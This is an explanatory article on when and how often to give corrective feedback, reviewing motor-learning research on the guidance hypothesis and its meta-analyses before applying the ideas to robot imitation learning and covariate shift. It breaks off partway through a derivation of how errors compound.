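# When and How Finely to Give Human Corrective Feedback to Learning Agents

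## What is corrective feedback, and how do people and artificial agents learn from it?

Corrective feedback is information about what a learner should have done instead. A piano teacher gives it by pointing out the right fingering, and an engineer gives it by pushing a robot's arm back onto the right path. Psychologists have studied how feedback shapes human movement since the early twentieth century. The idea that machines could learn from human teaching is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people could teach a machine much as they teach a child, and to John McCarthy, whose 1959 "Advice Taker" was a design for a program that could learn by being told.

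In a typical case, a robot arm has learned from recorded examples to pick up mugs by the handle and set them on a shelf, and a human supervisor stands by with a controller. On one mug, the gripper comes in two centimetres too far to the left. The supervisor can take over at once. Waiting is also reasonable, since the arm may correct itself, and if it doesn't, the supervisor will at least see how the grip fails. The supervisor can also ignore the error, because a gripper that closes on the body of the mug will usually still get it onto the shelf.

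The supervisor makes several such choices over an afternoon, mostly without noticing. Correcting every mug takes a lot of attention and hides what the arm can do alone, but correcting only every tenth mug leaves many errors uncorrected. The supervisor can step in during the reach or after the mug has fallen. An error of two centimetres might be worth correcting when an error of two millimetres isn't. The supervisor can nudge the stick to the right, which conveys little, or steer the arm through the whole grasp. Some moments also matter more than others, because a sloppy swing across an empty table does no harm while a sloppy last centimetre can break a mug. The robot could also prompt a correction by stopping to ask for help. A programmer watching a coding agent work through forty files faces the same choices, though an error there could delete a database.

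### Feedback to a human learner

Motor learning is the ability to acquire, adapt and retain skilled movement. According to *Motor Learning* (Tsay, 2026), the brain predicts what a movement will feel and look like, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the mismatch to adjust the next attempt. It has to predict because the senses are slow. Signals about the body's position take roughly 50 milliseconds to arrive and visual signals roughly 100, so a cyclist who hits a rock is already falling by the time they arrive.

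People also adjust when a movement brings more or less reward than they expected, and they improve somewhat through repetition. They can also follow a deliberate strategy, such as an instruction to aim farther to the right. A coach's spoken correction presumably works mostly through strategy, at least at first. Tsay notes that researchers still disagree about whether these systems run independently, compete or help each other. Corrections to people therefore don't all act on a single mechanism.

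Some of the information that drives all this comes free. Intrinsic feedback is what the learner senses of its own action and result without outside help: the basketball player feels the wrist snap and sees the ball hit the rim. Augmented feedback comes from outside the learner, for example from a coach's remark or a displayed score. It may repeat what the player already knows or add something the player could not have sensed. (The vocabulary is not stable across fields. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, use "intrinsic feedback" for the brain signals of a human teacher, which electrodes pick up and a computer converts into a teaching signal for an agent. That has nothing to do with the learner's own senses.)

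The two main kinds of augmented feedback are knowledge of results (KR), which describes the outcome of an action, and knowledge of performance (KP), which describes how the learner carried it out. In an example from *The Role of Augmented Feedback on Motor Learning*, a golf instructor gives KR by saying that the shot went into the right rough, and KP by saying that the backswing was too short. The two are harder to distinguish when the movement is itself the goal, as in a dance step. For those cases, the systematic review *When is knowledge of performance (KP) superior to knowledge of results (KR)* (2021) counts an average error reported afterwards as KR and a graph of how the movement unfolded as KP.

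KR is enough when there is only one thing to change. Someone who is learning to slide a lever to a mark and hears "12 cm too far" knows what to do next. A gymnast who hears that a vault scored badly can't tell from the score whether the fault was in the run-up, the hands or the timing. KP can narrow that down. Descriptive KP reports what happened ("your elbow was bent"), while prescriptive KP compares the movement with a target or adds what to do about it ("straighten your elbow before you let go"). Prescriptive KP is the form of human feedback most similar to what roboticists call a correction.

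Feedback can also come during a movement (concurrent) or after it (terminal). In *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning*, Akizuki, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) had people squeeze a spring-loaded cylinder so that their grip force followed a target of 100 grams, then 400, then 250, for ten seconds each. One group watched its own force trace move over the target line while squeezing. Another squeezed in front of a blank screen and saw both lines for 30 seconds afterwards. The content and viewing time were the same, so the main difference between the groups was timing.

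### Performance and learning

A person can squeeze accurately by following a live trace on a screen, but this doesn't show that they have learned anything. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that an observer can measure during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later use of the skill. Either can improve without the other.

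Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, explain why practice scores are a poor guide to learning. Anything a trainer varies during practice can have a lasting effect, a temporary effect, or both. Fatigue and boredom temporarily lower scores, and a pep talk temporarily raises them. Feedback can also have a temporary effect, improving performance only while it is provided. During practice, an observer sees only the sum of these effects and can't tell which part will last.

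Their remedy is to test learners after a break. For example, two groups might learn foreign vocabulary, one with feedback after every trial and the other after every fifth. Both groups then stop practising for long enough that the temporary effects wear off, and take the same test under the same conditions. If each group kept its own feedback schedule during the test, the temporary differences would return, and nobody could tell them apart from learning.

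A retention test measures learning on the original task, without augmented feedback. Akizuki and colleagues, for instance, called their participants back after a week for four trials without any display. A transfer test changes the task or its surroundings, as when someone who trained in a quiet classroom has to perform in a hot, noisy workplace. Schmidt and Bjork treat success in a transfer test as one measure of learning, whereas many trainers think of generalisation as separate from learning. According to *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, motor-learning researchers began in the late twentieth century to favour tests about 24 hours after practice over practice curves and immediate tests. Research on feedback was central to that shift, especially after Salmoni and colleagues published the guidance hypothesis in 1984. The hypothesis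 claims that frequent augmented feedback improves performance during practice but makes the learner depend on it.

The test requires equal conditions, but those conditions can include feedback. Removing feedback is the right choice when the learner will eventually act alone, as an athlete does in competition, but less obviously so for a skill that people will always use with instruments in front of them.

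Trainers outside the laboratory can rarely run such a test. They see their students practise, but the students use the skill months later or somewhere else, and employers may judge the trainers by how well the students do in training. The supervisor of the mug robot has much the same problem. If the arm shelves 48 out of 50 mugs while the supervisor takes over on 20 of them, the 48 is a measure of the arm and the supervisor together. The nearest machine equivalent of a retention test is to stop all training and count how many mugs the arm shelves without the supervisor's help.

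### Policies and behaviour cloning

What an artificial agent learns is a policy: the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The state is whatever the agent has to go on at that moment. For the robot this might be a camera image and the angles of its joints, and for a coding agent the task description, the files it has opened and the output of the last command. An action is a motor command in the first case and an edit or a command in the second. In the notation of Najar and Chetouani, a policy π assigns a probability to every action a in every state s:

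$$\pi(s,a) = \Pr(a \mid s)$$

In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights.

Reinforcement learning sets the weights by having the agent try actions and shift towards those that lead to more numerical reward. Imitation learning instead uses demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the agent to predict the expert's action from the state at each moment of a recording.

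Training then lowers a loss, a single number that measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's across the dataset. For continuous commands such as joint speeds, the loss is commonly the average squared difference between their actions. For a choice among separate options, it is commonly the average of −ln π(s,a), where a is the expert's choice. This penalty is zero when the policy gives the expert's choice a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. A routine called an optimiser works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times.

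Averaging demonstrations can by itself produce a bad action. If half the demonstrators approach a mug from the left and half from the right, the action with the smallest average squared error goes down the middle, into the mug. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, describe several families of policy that avoid this by representing a distribution of good actions. They also note that even these policies cannot do better than their demonstrations if they are trained only to copy.

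Another weakness is covariate shift. The training data contain the states the expert reached, but the trained policy must act in the states its own actions lead to, and the two sets can diverge. If the mug robot's arm arrives two centimetres to the left of the handle, its next movement may well take it farther off, because no expert made that error and so no recording shows how to correct it.

Interactive imitation learning addresses this problem. A policy first trains on demonstrations and then runs in the real world, where a person watches and gives feedback on what it does. Many of these methods build on DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which an expert labels the states that the learner itself visits.

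### Evaluative feedback, corrective feedback and interventions

Welte and Rayyes divide the feedback in such systems into two kinds. Evaluative feedback is a judgment of how well the agent did, such as a score, a "good" or "wrong", or a preference between two attempts. Corrective feedback indicates what the agent should do instead. An absolute correction replaces the agent's action with another one, while a relative correction shifts it, for example a little to the right.

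A toy calculation shows how much the choice matters. Some policies keep a numerical preference w(s,a) for each action and turn the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula, which Najar and Chetouani give as

$$\pi_w(s,a) = \frac{e^{w(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{w(s,b)}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b. Say the robot can grip a mug by the handle, the rim or the body, and all three preferences start at 0, so that each grip has a probability of one third. The robot tries the body. If the supervisor presses a "bad" button and the algorithm lowers that preference by 1, the body falls to about 16% and the other two rise to about 42% each. The robot still has to find out by trial which of those two is right. If the supervisor indicates the handle and the algorithm raises that preference by 1, the handle goes to about 58% and the others drop to 21%. With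 three options the difference is modest. A robot hand with twenty joints has an enormous number of possible actions, and a verdict that one of them was bad rules out very little.

Evaluative feedback takes less skill to give than corrective feedback. Many people who could never steer a twenty-joint robot hand can say which of two attempts looked better. Evaluative feedback also leaves the agent free to find solutions its teacher wouldn't have thought of. However, the agent needs more trial and error, which takes time on a physical robot and sometimes causes damage. Corrections help the agent more directly, but their quality is limited by the skill of the person who makes them.

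The knowledge of results (KR) given to human learners can be evaluative or corrective. A bare score is evaluative, but "12 cm too far" gives a direction and a size, so for someone moving a lever along a single track it amounts to a relative correction.

An intervention is a takeover in which the human stops the agent and acts in its place. It provides an absolute correction for every moment it lasts. It also provides an evaluative signal, because people seldom take over when the agent is doing well. Some methods that Welte and Rayyes survey use only the evaluative signal. They train the agent to make takeovers less likely and ignore what the person did during them, so they tolerate unskilled teachers better. Another method, by Spencer and colleagues, treats states in which the expert does not intervene as acceptable, an assumption that fails if the expert is not paying attention.

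Timing enters the definitions too. For Najar and Chetouani, guidance is about an action still to come and feedback is about one already taken. "Handle", said before the arm moves, is guidance. The same word after a miss is corrective feedback, and the algorithm has to attach it to the earlier state, when the choice was still open, and not to the state in which the word arrived. (The "guidance" in the guidance hypothesis is a different thing: it covers any augmented feedback that steers the learner, including feedback after the movement.)

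### How a correction changes each kind of learner

People learn from a few trials. The whole practice session in the grip-force experiment was twelve 40-second trials. Someone who hears "you're squeezing too early" can act on it in the next trial because they already know what squeezing is, what "early" means, and roughly why the feedback matters.

An optimiser updates a network using stored data. If the supervisor takes over from the mug robot for two seconds and the system records ten readings a second, it adds twenty new pairs of state and action to a file. Welte and Rayyes describe DexCap, a system for two-handed household tasks, in which the policy trains on both such corrections and the original demonstrations. Some algorithms update after every step instead of in batches, but each update still typically changes the weights only slightly. The quantities of data also differ. Diffusion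 policies, a recent type that builds an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, often need more than 100 expert demonstrations to become proficient at a task.

An agent's designers therefore partly decide how much those twenty pairs matter, whereas a coach can't make a pupil relive one remark a thousand times. Intervention Weighted Regression, another method in the survey, keeps the human's data and the agent's own data in separate sets and draws equally from both, so a short takeover influences training far more than its length would suggest.

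People and networks also forget differently. People forget some of what they learn within a week, so a retention test given a week later shows how much they kept. A network's stored weights do not change with time, although later training can overwrite what they encode. The delay is therefore uninformative for a network, but testing without the teacher still applies. Motivation, boredom and attention may explain some of feedback's effects on people, but they have no obvious counterpart in behaviour cloning.

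Agents built on language models fall between the two. A single remark from a programmer, such as "don't touch the test files", can change what a coding agent does from the next step onwards, much as it would with a person. The remark works because it stays in the text that the model reads, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its effect therefore ends with the session unless someone saves the instruction for later sessions or trains the model on the exchange.

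## Do people learn better when they are corrected less often?

For most of the twentieth century, the accepted answer was no. *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory* (McKay, 2020) traces this view to 1905, when Judd reported that people who were never told how they had done did not improve. By 1961 researchers took it as established that people improve with knowledge of results (KR), don't improve without it, and get worse once it stops, so the natural advice was to give plenty of it.

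The drop after feedback stops has two possible explanations. The learners may have had the skill and lost it, or they may never have had it, and the feedback only raised their scores while it lasted. The second explanation gained support as retention tests became more common, and Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter built the guidance hypothesis on it. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a progress report to the US Army for 1985–86, Schmidt and Shapiro concluded from six experiments that richer knowledge of results in training may make people rely on it too much and fail to learn the features of the task that they need when feedback is poor or missing, as in marksmanship.

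### The guidance hypothesis

Relative frequency is the share of practice trials on which the learner gets augmented feedback. Someone who throws 100 darts blindfolded and hears where 50 of them landed has practised at a relative frequency of 50%. The guidance hypothesis, which claims that learners come to depend on frequent feedback, is mainly about relative frequency. Experimenters usually give each group the same number of trials, so a group at 50% gets half as many corrections as a group at 100%. If the 50% group learns more, the extra corrections did the 100% group net harm.

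One proposed mechanism is that frequent feedback leads learners to neglect intrinsic feedback, which is what they sense of the movement themselves. Someone who pulls a lever blindfolded and always hears an error such as "12 cm too far" doesn't need to notice how far their arm seemed to move, but in a test without feedback they have only that feeling to go on. On practice trials without feedback, learners have to judge the movement themselves, as they will in the test. McKay describes supporting evidence from a 2001 experiment by Guadagnoli and Kohl, in which people learned more from frequent KR if they had to estimate their own error before hearing it. To make the estimate, they had to use their own senses and couldn't rely on the feedback alone.

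The other mechanism is over-correction. No one can repeat a movement exactly, so some of every error is random. A learner who hears about each error will be tempted to fix all of it, including the part that would not have recurred. Schmidt called these changes maladaptive short-term corrections.

A toy model (it is an illustration and not part of the hypothesis) gives an idea of the cost. Say a learner's aim is already right and each result x misses the target by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If the learner leaves the aim alone, the results have a variance of σ². If the learner instead shifts the aim after every trial by a fraction k of the last error, the variance settles at

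$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{2-k}$$

If the aim has no constant error, correcting the full error (k = 1) doubles the variance from σ² to 2σ², which makes the typical miss about 41% larger. Correcting half the error makes it about 15% larger. If the aim is off by a constant amount b, making no correction gives an average squared error of b² + σ², while full correction still gives 2σ² after the first trial, so full correction is better whenever b is larger than σ. Beginners' aim is often far off, while practised performers' aim usually isn't, which is one argument for giving plenty of feedback early and reducing it later.

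Over-correction should hurt performance during practice by making movements less consistent. It presumably harms retention too only if the constant changes stop the learner from settling on a stable movement to remember.

The hypothesis is testable because it predicts a specific pattern over time. Learners who get frequent feedback should do better during practice than learners who get less, but worse on a later retention test, which researchers call a reversal effect. An early advantage that had only disappeared by the next day would not support the prediction.

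### Experiments in its favour

Winstein and Schmidt ran an influential set of experiments in 1990 in which people learned to move a lever through a set pattern. In the first experiment, feedback after every attempt did not harm learning. In the second, they compared it with a faded schedule, which gave feedback after half the attempts on average, often at first and less often as practice went on. The people who received less feedback did better at retention. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, put the advantage at 0.67 standard deviations.

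That figure is an effect size, the usual currency for comparing experiments whose raw scores are in different units:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{reduced}} - M_{\text{full}}}{SD}$$

M is a group's average score, with signs set so that higher is better, and SD is the spread of scores within a group. A positive value means that the group with less feedback did better. At 0.67, a randomly chosen person from the reduced-feedback group would beat a randomly chosen person from the full-feedback group about 68% of the time, which would be a useful gain at no extra expense.

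However, the two experiments differ in more than one respect, so it is unclear whether the lower frequency or the fading was responsible. Chen, in *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)*, found no special benefit from fading, although it makes intuitive sense. The task was to time a response to a moving signal, and the best schedule for retention and transfer was KR on 30% of trials, spread evenly through practice. Less frequent KR did not lower scores during practice, so only half of the predicted reversal appeared.

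Some researchers suspected that the benefit applied to only part of a skill. A movement such as a sequence of key presses has a rhythm (how long each part takes relative to the others) and an overall speed. Many theorists hold that people store the rhythm as a general program and set the speed as a parameter each time, which lets them play the same tune faster or slower. According to *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing*, earlier experiments had suggested that less KR helps people learn the program but makes them worse at setting the parameter. If so, whether less KR appears to help a learner could depend on whether the experimenter scores rhythm or overall speed.

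The strongest signs of dependence come from concurrent (live) feedback. In one experiment, 48 people tried to produce a force that followed a five-second waveform on a monitor. Live feedback guided them very effectively, but they performed extremely poorly when it was removed for the retention test. People who had practised with it less often were less dependent on it. A follow-up with 36 people showed that live feedback could guide practice without creating this dependence. People learned better when they got feedback both during and after one trial, and none on the next. The trials without feedback may have helped because someone who follows a live trace can do the whole task by eye without having to learn what the right force feels like.

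### Contrary results

Live feedback does not always have this effect. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016) taught 20 blindfolded people to reach for a target with an odd movement, similar to a hook punch. Sensors measured elbow and shoulder angles, and every 10 milliseconds a computer compared them with a target pattern made by distorting that person's own normal reach. Participants heard a tone through headphones that got louder the further the arm was from the pattern. The tone was 20 decibels above the person's hearing threshold for an error of 10 degrees, and at the threshold for a perfect match.

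Ten people heard the tone on all 100 practice trials and ten heard it on every other trial. Both groups improved by about the same amount. They then did 25 trials without the tone straight away and another 25 the next day. At both tests, the people who had always heard the tone made smaller errors (F(1,18) = 4.86, p < .05). That corresponds to an advantage of about one standard deviation for full feedback, which is larger than the advantage for reduced feedback in Winstein and Schmidt's second experiment. The groups did not differ significantly in how variable their movements were, so there was no sign of over-correction. Fujii and colleagues had predicted that full feedback would lead to larger errors and more variable movements.

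With ten people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The task may also have favoured more feedback, because attention to intrinsic feedback only helps someone who knows roughly what a correct movement feels like. Participants could feel what their arm had done, but the target was unfamiliar and they couldn't see, so on trials without external feedback they had little idea what they should have done.

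A more recent experiment is harder to classify. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues, 2024), 60 young adults stood on a seesaw that tipped forwards and backwards and tried to keep it level for 30 seconds at a time. Depending on their group, they saw their balance as a moving line on a screen during none, a third, two thirds or all of the 12 training trials. Everyone took the same tests without feedback before training, just after it and a day later.

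Only the 67% group was significantly steadier after training than before, and it remained so the next day. The 100% group got significantly worse between the end of training and the next day. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues conclude that the results support the guidance hypothesis. The groups changed differently over time (p = .005 for the interaction), but no two groups differed significantly at any test. A significant improvement in one group but not in another doesn't show that the first group did better. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why 67% should work and 33% should not, except that learners need some minimum of feedback, which it doesn't specify. No group's training carried over to a seesaw that tipped from side to side.

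McKay's golf experiment looks like a fairer test, since it used KR after the movement, as in the original hypothesis, and a fading schedule modelled on Winstein and Schmidt's. People putted towards a spot 1.83 metres away from behind a curtain that hid where the ball stopped. They therefore depended on the experimenter to tell them, in grid squares of five centimetres, how far they had missed in each direction. Half of the 56 participants heard this after all 50 practice putts. The others heard it after 80% of putts in the first block of five, 60% in the next four blocks, 40% in the four after that and 20% in the last, which averages 50%. (The design also varied whether people could choose the colour of the ball, to test a theory about motivation. The choice made no significant difference to accuracy.)

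In the last block of practice, the average miss was about 22 cm with full feedback and 23 cm with faded feedback. The next day, without feedback, the averages were 31 cm and 33 cm, and for a farther target they were 47 cm and 54 cm. The full-feedback group was slightly ahead throughout. By chance, though, that group had started out much worse, missing by an average of 52 cm before practice, compared with 36 cm for the faded-feedback group. Once McKay adjusted for this difference, the full-feedback group's advantage was just significant (p = .049). McKay distrusted the result and recruited 16 more people, assigning them in a way that evened out the groups' starting ability. The advantage was then no longer significant (p = .265). The journal version, *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* (2020), describes the results as inconsistent with the guidance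 hypothesis. They are about equally strong evidence against the view that more feedback is better.

### Simple and complex tasks

In a 2002 review, Wulf and Shea concluded that findings from simple tasks do not carry over to complex skills, which would reconcile these results. They noted that the experiments supporting the hypothesis mostly used simple laboratory tasks, such as moving a lever, while experiments with skills closer to real life tended to find the opposite. For example, *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998) reports that frequent feedback helped people learn slalom-like movements on a ski simulator. Fujii and colleagues give the same explanation for their own result, and mention that some participants found the reaching task very demanding.

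Complexity might matter for two reasons. Marschall and colleagues suspect that in many laboratory experiments people reached their final level in the first block or two of practice. If they kept getting feedback on every trial after that, it was mostly about random error, which is harmful to correct in the toy model. Someone on a ski simulator, by contrast, still has large faults to fix after many trials. Real skills also provide more intrinsic feedback. A footballer sees where the ball goes whether or not a coach comments, so the coach's comments are less likely to displace that feedback.

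The evidence for the complexity account is not clear-cut, because much of it comes from experiments that also varied the kind of feedback. McKay describes work by Wulf and others in which the best frequency depended on where the feedback directed the learner's attention. Less frequent feedback led to more learning when the comments were about the body ("internal focus"), as the guidance hypothesis predicts, but more frequent feedback led to more learning when they were about the effect of the movement ("external focus"). The same pattern appeared in children learning a soccer throw-in. The task was equally complex in both conditions, so complexity can't explain the difference.

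Attentional focus is now a less secure explanation. McKay (2024), in *Reporting bias, not external focus*, reanalysed that literature and found that the average benefit of an external focus is small to nil after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. External focus could still interact with feedback frequency, but the interaction is less likely to be large.

Wulf and Shea's argument has a weak form, that the laboratory benefit of less feedback does not appear in complex skills, and a strong form, that complex skills need more feedback. When Marschall and colleagues separated laboratory tasks from sports tasks, they found the reversal only in the laboratory tasks, where the groups given less feedback were 0.25 standard deviations worse in practice, 0.27 better a few minutes later and 0.38 better after a day or more. They found no systematic pattern in either direction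 in sports tasks, which supports the weak form. Individual experiments, such as those with the ski simulator and the reaching task, support the strong form, but the pooled data provide no comparable support.

### The meta-analyses

Some experiments favor full feedback and others favor reduced feedback, so the pooled results matter more than any single experiment. Three meta-analyses have compared the two, and the table gives their average effects. A positive number again means that people with less feedback did better.

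| Analysis | Evidence | During practice | Soon after practice | About a day later or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marschall and colleagues | 40 studies | −0.21 (significant) | 0.15 | 0.22 (significant) |
| *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* | 37 studies, 1,145 people | not part of the comparison | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* | 61 papers, 75 effects, 2,228 people | no significant effect | no significant effect | no significant effect |

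Marschall and colleagues did not interpret their results as support for the guidance hypothesis, although the numbers at first appear to match its predictions exactly. Both significant averages are small. Adding two studies with an effect of zero would have brought the practice effect below 0.2, which they treated as the minimum for a weak effect, and adding three would have done the same for delayed retention.

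Marschall and colleagues also had strong reason to think that such studies exist. Many papers on feedback frequency left out the means and standard deviations that a meta-analysis needs, most often when a result was not significant. Marschall and colleagues therefore counted how many of the excluded studies supported the hypothesis. For practice scores, 14 of the 25 studies with usable numbers supported it, but only 4 of the 43 without them did. For delayed retention, the counts were 15 of 25 and 4 of 23. A non-significant result in a small experiment doesn't prove there is no effect, so these counts somewhat overstate the failures, but it is hard to believe that the averages would have held up if all the papers had reported their data.

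They cite a 1989 paper in which Wulf and Schmidt reported 23 separate results from comparing knowledge of results (KR) on 100% and 67% of trials. Six were significant, and one of those could count as confirming the reversal. Wulf and Schmidt nevertheless presented that one result in their discussion as support for a general claim about how people learn movement programs.

The breakdown by type of study offers only tentative evidence, partly because several subgroups contain only a handful of studies. The reversal was clearest where people practised more than 90 times, with retention advantages of 0.68 soon afterwards and 0.55 later. This fits the hypothesis that learners come to depend on feedback, since dependence should take time to build up. However, the pattern was clearer in the studies that Marschall and colleagues rated as poor than in the ones they rated as good. They also name parameter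 learning as a condition for the reversal in their abstract, but their results show it for tasks that involve learning a program, with no significant effect for parameters alone. The results section agrees better with the earlier suggestions about rhythm and speed.

The analysis of 37 studies tested the reversal more directly. Its researchers registered their plan in advance, requested missing data from the original research teams, and measured the numbers off published graphs when those requests failed. The benefit of less feedback was larger after a day (g = 0.21) than straight after practice (g = 0.06), where g is d corrected for small samples, but the difference between the two tests was not statistically significant (p = .47). The argument for delayed tests in feedback research rests partly on the claim that feedback frequency has different effects at different times.

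McKay and colleagues also included practice scores. They screened 1,662 articles, and their analysis covered about twice as many people as the previous one. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback at any time point, and no significant change from practice or immediate retention to delayed retention. Results varied a great deal between experiments, and none of the features they examined significantly explained the variation. They also ran a z-curve analysis, which uses the spread of published test statistics to estimate how likely the experiments were to detect the effects being studied. The experiments were severely underpowered by that estimate.

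### How to read a null average

By a rough calculation, the experiments seriously lack power. McKay and colleagues had 2,228 people for 75 effects, or about 30 per effect. With 15 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true benefit were 0.21 standard deviations, such an experiment would detect it less than one time in ten, and any significant result would overstate it more than threefold. An 80% chance of detecting a benefit of that size would require roughly 350 people per group.

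No frequency experiment described here comes close to that number, and newer studies also fall short. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues mention the problem of low statistical power in their introduction, but chose their own sample size by assuming an effect of 1.3 standard deviations, about six times what the meta-analyses suggest.

The absence of a significant average effect therefore doesn't show that feedback frequency makes no difference. Much of the evidence is compatible with either a true average of zero or one of 0.2 in favour of less feedback. The meta-analyses do rule out, or at least make very hard to defend, the kind of large, general benefit from less feedback that textbooks have taught as a basic principle.

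The variation between experiments adds a separate difficulty. A standard model for combining experiments is

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

where y_i is the effect measured in experiment i, μ is the average true effect, u_i is how far the true effect in that particular setting departs from the average, and e_i is sampling error. High heterogeneity means that the u_i are large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 0.2 and the u_i have a standard deviation of 0.4. Less feedback would then truly harm learning in about 31% of settings, and it would help by more than half a standard deviation in about 23%. The average would be a poor guide for a coach in any one of them. It is also possible that μ is close to zero because frequent feedback causes real dependence in some tasks and real learning in others. Nobody has yet established which tasks are which. That McKay and colleagues found no significant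 moderator is only weak evidence that none exists, since it takes even more data to explain variation than to estimate an average.

Defenders of the guidance hypothesis can point to more than this uncertainty. Magill and Anderson reviewed the research in 2013 and judged the hypothesis a robust explanation of the effects of augmented feedback. Several of its predictions about factors other than frequency have also succeeded. Experimenters have reported better learning when they asked people to estimate their own errors, delayed KR until a few more trials had passed, or gave it as a summary of several trials. All of these make learners rely on their own senses for a while. On this view, what matters is whether the learner processes intrinsic feedback. The percentage of trials with feedback is only a crude proxy for that, so its weak average effect is not surprising. This argument has some force,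 but much of the support comes from the same small-sample literature, which tends to report successes, so it is hard to know how many of those predictions would hold up in large experiments.

McKay defends the hypothesis on narrower grounds. Its main prediction is about KR, but several of the contrary experiments, including those on attentional focus, used knowledge of performance (KP). Fujii and colleagues' tone was also KP. These experiments may show only that KP works differently. However, Salmoni and colleagues themselves suggested that the two might work in similar ways, and other researchers have reported the guidance pattern with KP, so accepting this defence means giving up part of the original claim.

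A rival explanation for the cases where less feedback does win is that the retention test favours people who practised with less of it. Both groups are tested without feedback, but only the reduced group has practised that way. People who had feedback on every trial may do worse for a while because the situation is unfamiliar, even if they learned just as much. Marschall and colleagues favour this account, known as the specificity hypothesis, because the advantage of less feedback shrank between the early and late tests in most of the subgroups where they saw a reversal. The matter is unsettled, though, because the overall average advantage grew between the two tests, from 0.15 to 0.22 in their own analysis and from 0.06 to 0.21 in the later one.

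The difference between the two explanations may not matter much to someone who trains people, because under either one, some practice without feedback is sensible if the learner will eventually have to perform without it. Marschall and colleagues conclude from their weak effects that a teacher doesn't have to comment on every attempt, a conclusion they call "exoneration". On average, the missing comments seem to do little or no harm by the next day. The reaching experiment suggests an exception for learners who cannot yet tell what a correct attempt would be like, because they can learn almost nothing from an attempt without feedback.

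## How often should an artificial agent be corrected, and can it come to depend on its teacher?

If the guidance hypothesis held for machines, the supervisor of the mug robot would do well to ration corrections. The argument would run as follows. Constant correction makes people dependent on it, and it does so because they neglect their own signals. Artificial agents have a matching weakness, so constant correction will make them dependent too. (Both this argument and the analysis of it below are a reconstruction. None of the researchers named here puts it in this form.)

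The claim about people is shaky, since meta-analyses of feedback frequency found no reliable average effect. The claim about neglect has some support, including an experiment in which people learned more from frequent knowledge of results (KR) when they first had to estimate their own error. Neither claim settles whether artificial agents come to depend on their teachers, because an agent could fail without its teacher for different reasons than a person would. Whether agents have a similar weakness depends on what a correction does during training. It can be a label for the optimiser, an input to the agent, or a takeover that changes which states the agent reaches.

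### Labels, inputs and takeovers

Suppose the supervisor watches recordings of the mug robot afterwards and marks, for each frame, what the arm should have done. The optimiser then adjusts the policy to produce that action from the camera image and joint angles. The policy receives these same inputs whether or not anyone is supervising, and the correction is never one of them, so the policy can't come to rely on corrections that later stop. It should learn at least as much from a thousand labelled frames as from a hundred, provided the labels are accurate. Relative frequency, which matters so much in the human experiments, is hardly useful here. The number of labels and the range of states they cover both matter.

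Things are different if the correction is an input. Say the supervisor's software draws an arrow on the camera image that gives the distance to the handle, and the arm could also work out that distance from the image alone. Call the distance from the image s and the distance from the arrow c, and let the policy move the arm by

$$w_s s + w_c c$$

where both weights start at 0. Since s and c are always equal in training, each update raises both weights by the same amount, and learning stops when they add up to 1, at 0.5 each. With the arrow, the arm moves exactly the right distance. Without it (c = 0), the arm moves half as far as it should. More training with the arrow would change nothing, because the error is already zero.

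This dependence is much like the kind the guidance hypothesis describes, and the traditional remedy of withholding guidance on some trials works here too. If some training trials lack the arrow, only a weight of 1 for the image and 0 for the arrow gives no error both with and without it. In this toy model, training with any share of trials without the arrow eventually leads to these weights.

Language-model agents receive many of their corrections as text in their context, such as a programmer's reminder about the test files. These corrections don't change the model's weights, so they can't make it worse at working alone. But if a developer later trains the model on transcripts full of such reminders, it might learn to follow them without learning to do the right thing unprompted. Deleting the reminders from some transcripts, while keeping the corrected behaviour, would presumably help. None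 of the agent experiments described below tests this.

In a takeover, the supervisor grabs the controller whenever the gripper drifts. The arm then spends most of its time in states that the supervisor would have reached anyway, and the dataset contains few examples of what to do after a large drift. Without the supervisor, the arm drifts further and fails because it lacks data from the states it reaches, a problem called covariate shift. This looks like dependence from the outside, since the arm does well with its teacher and badly alone, but the policy hasn't neglected any signal, and cutting the number of corrections wouldn't supply the missing data.

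### How one error leads to more

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of how quickly covariate shift can do damage. Take a task of T steps and a behaviour-cloned policy that picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. In the worst case, the first wrong action leads to a state that no recording covers, and every later action is wrong as well. The action at step t is then wrong if the agent has made its first error by step t, which has a probability of at most tε. Over the whole task, the expected number of wrong actions is at most

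$$\varepsilon(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

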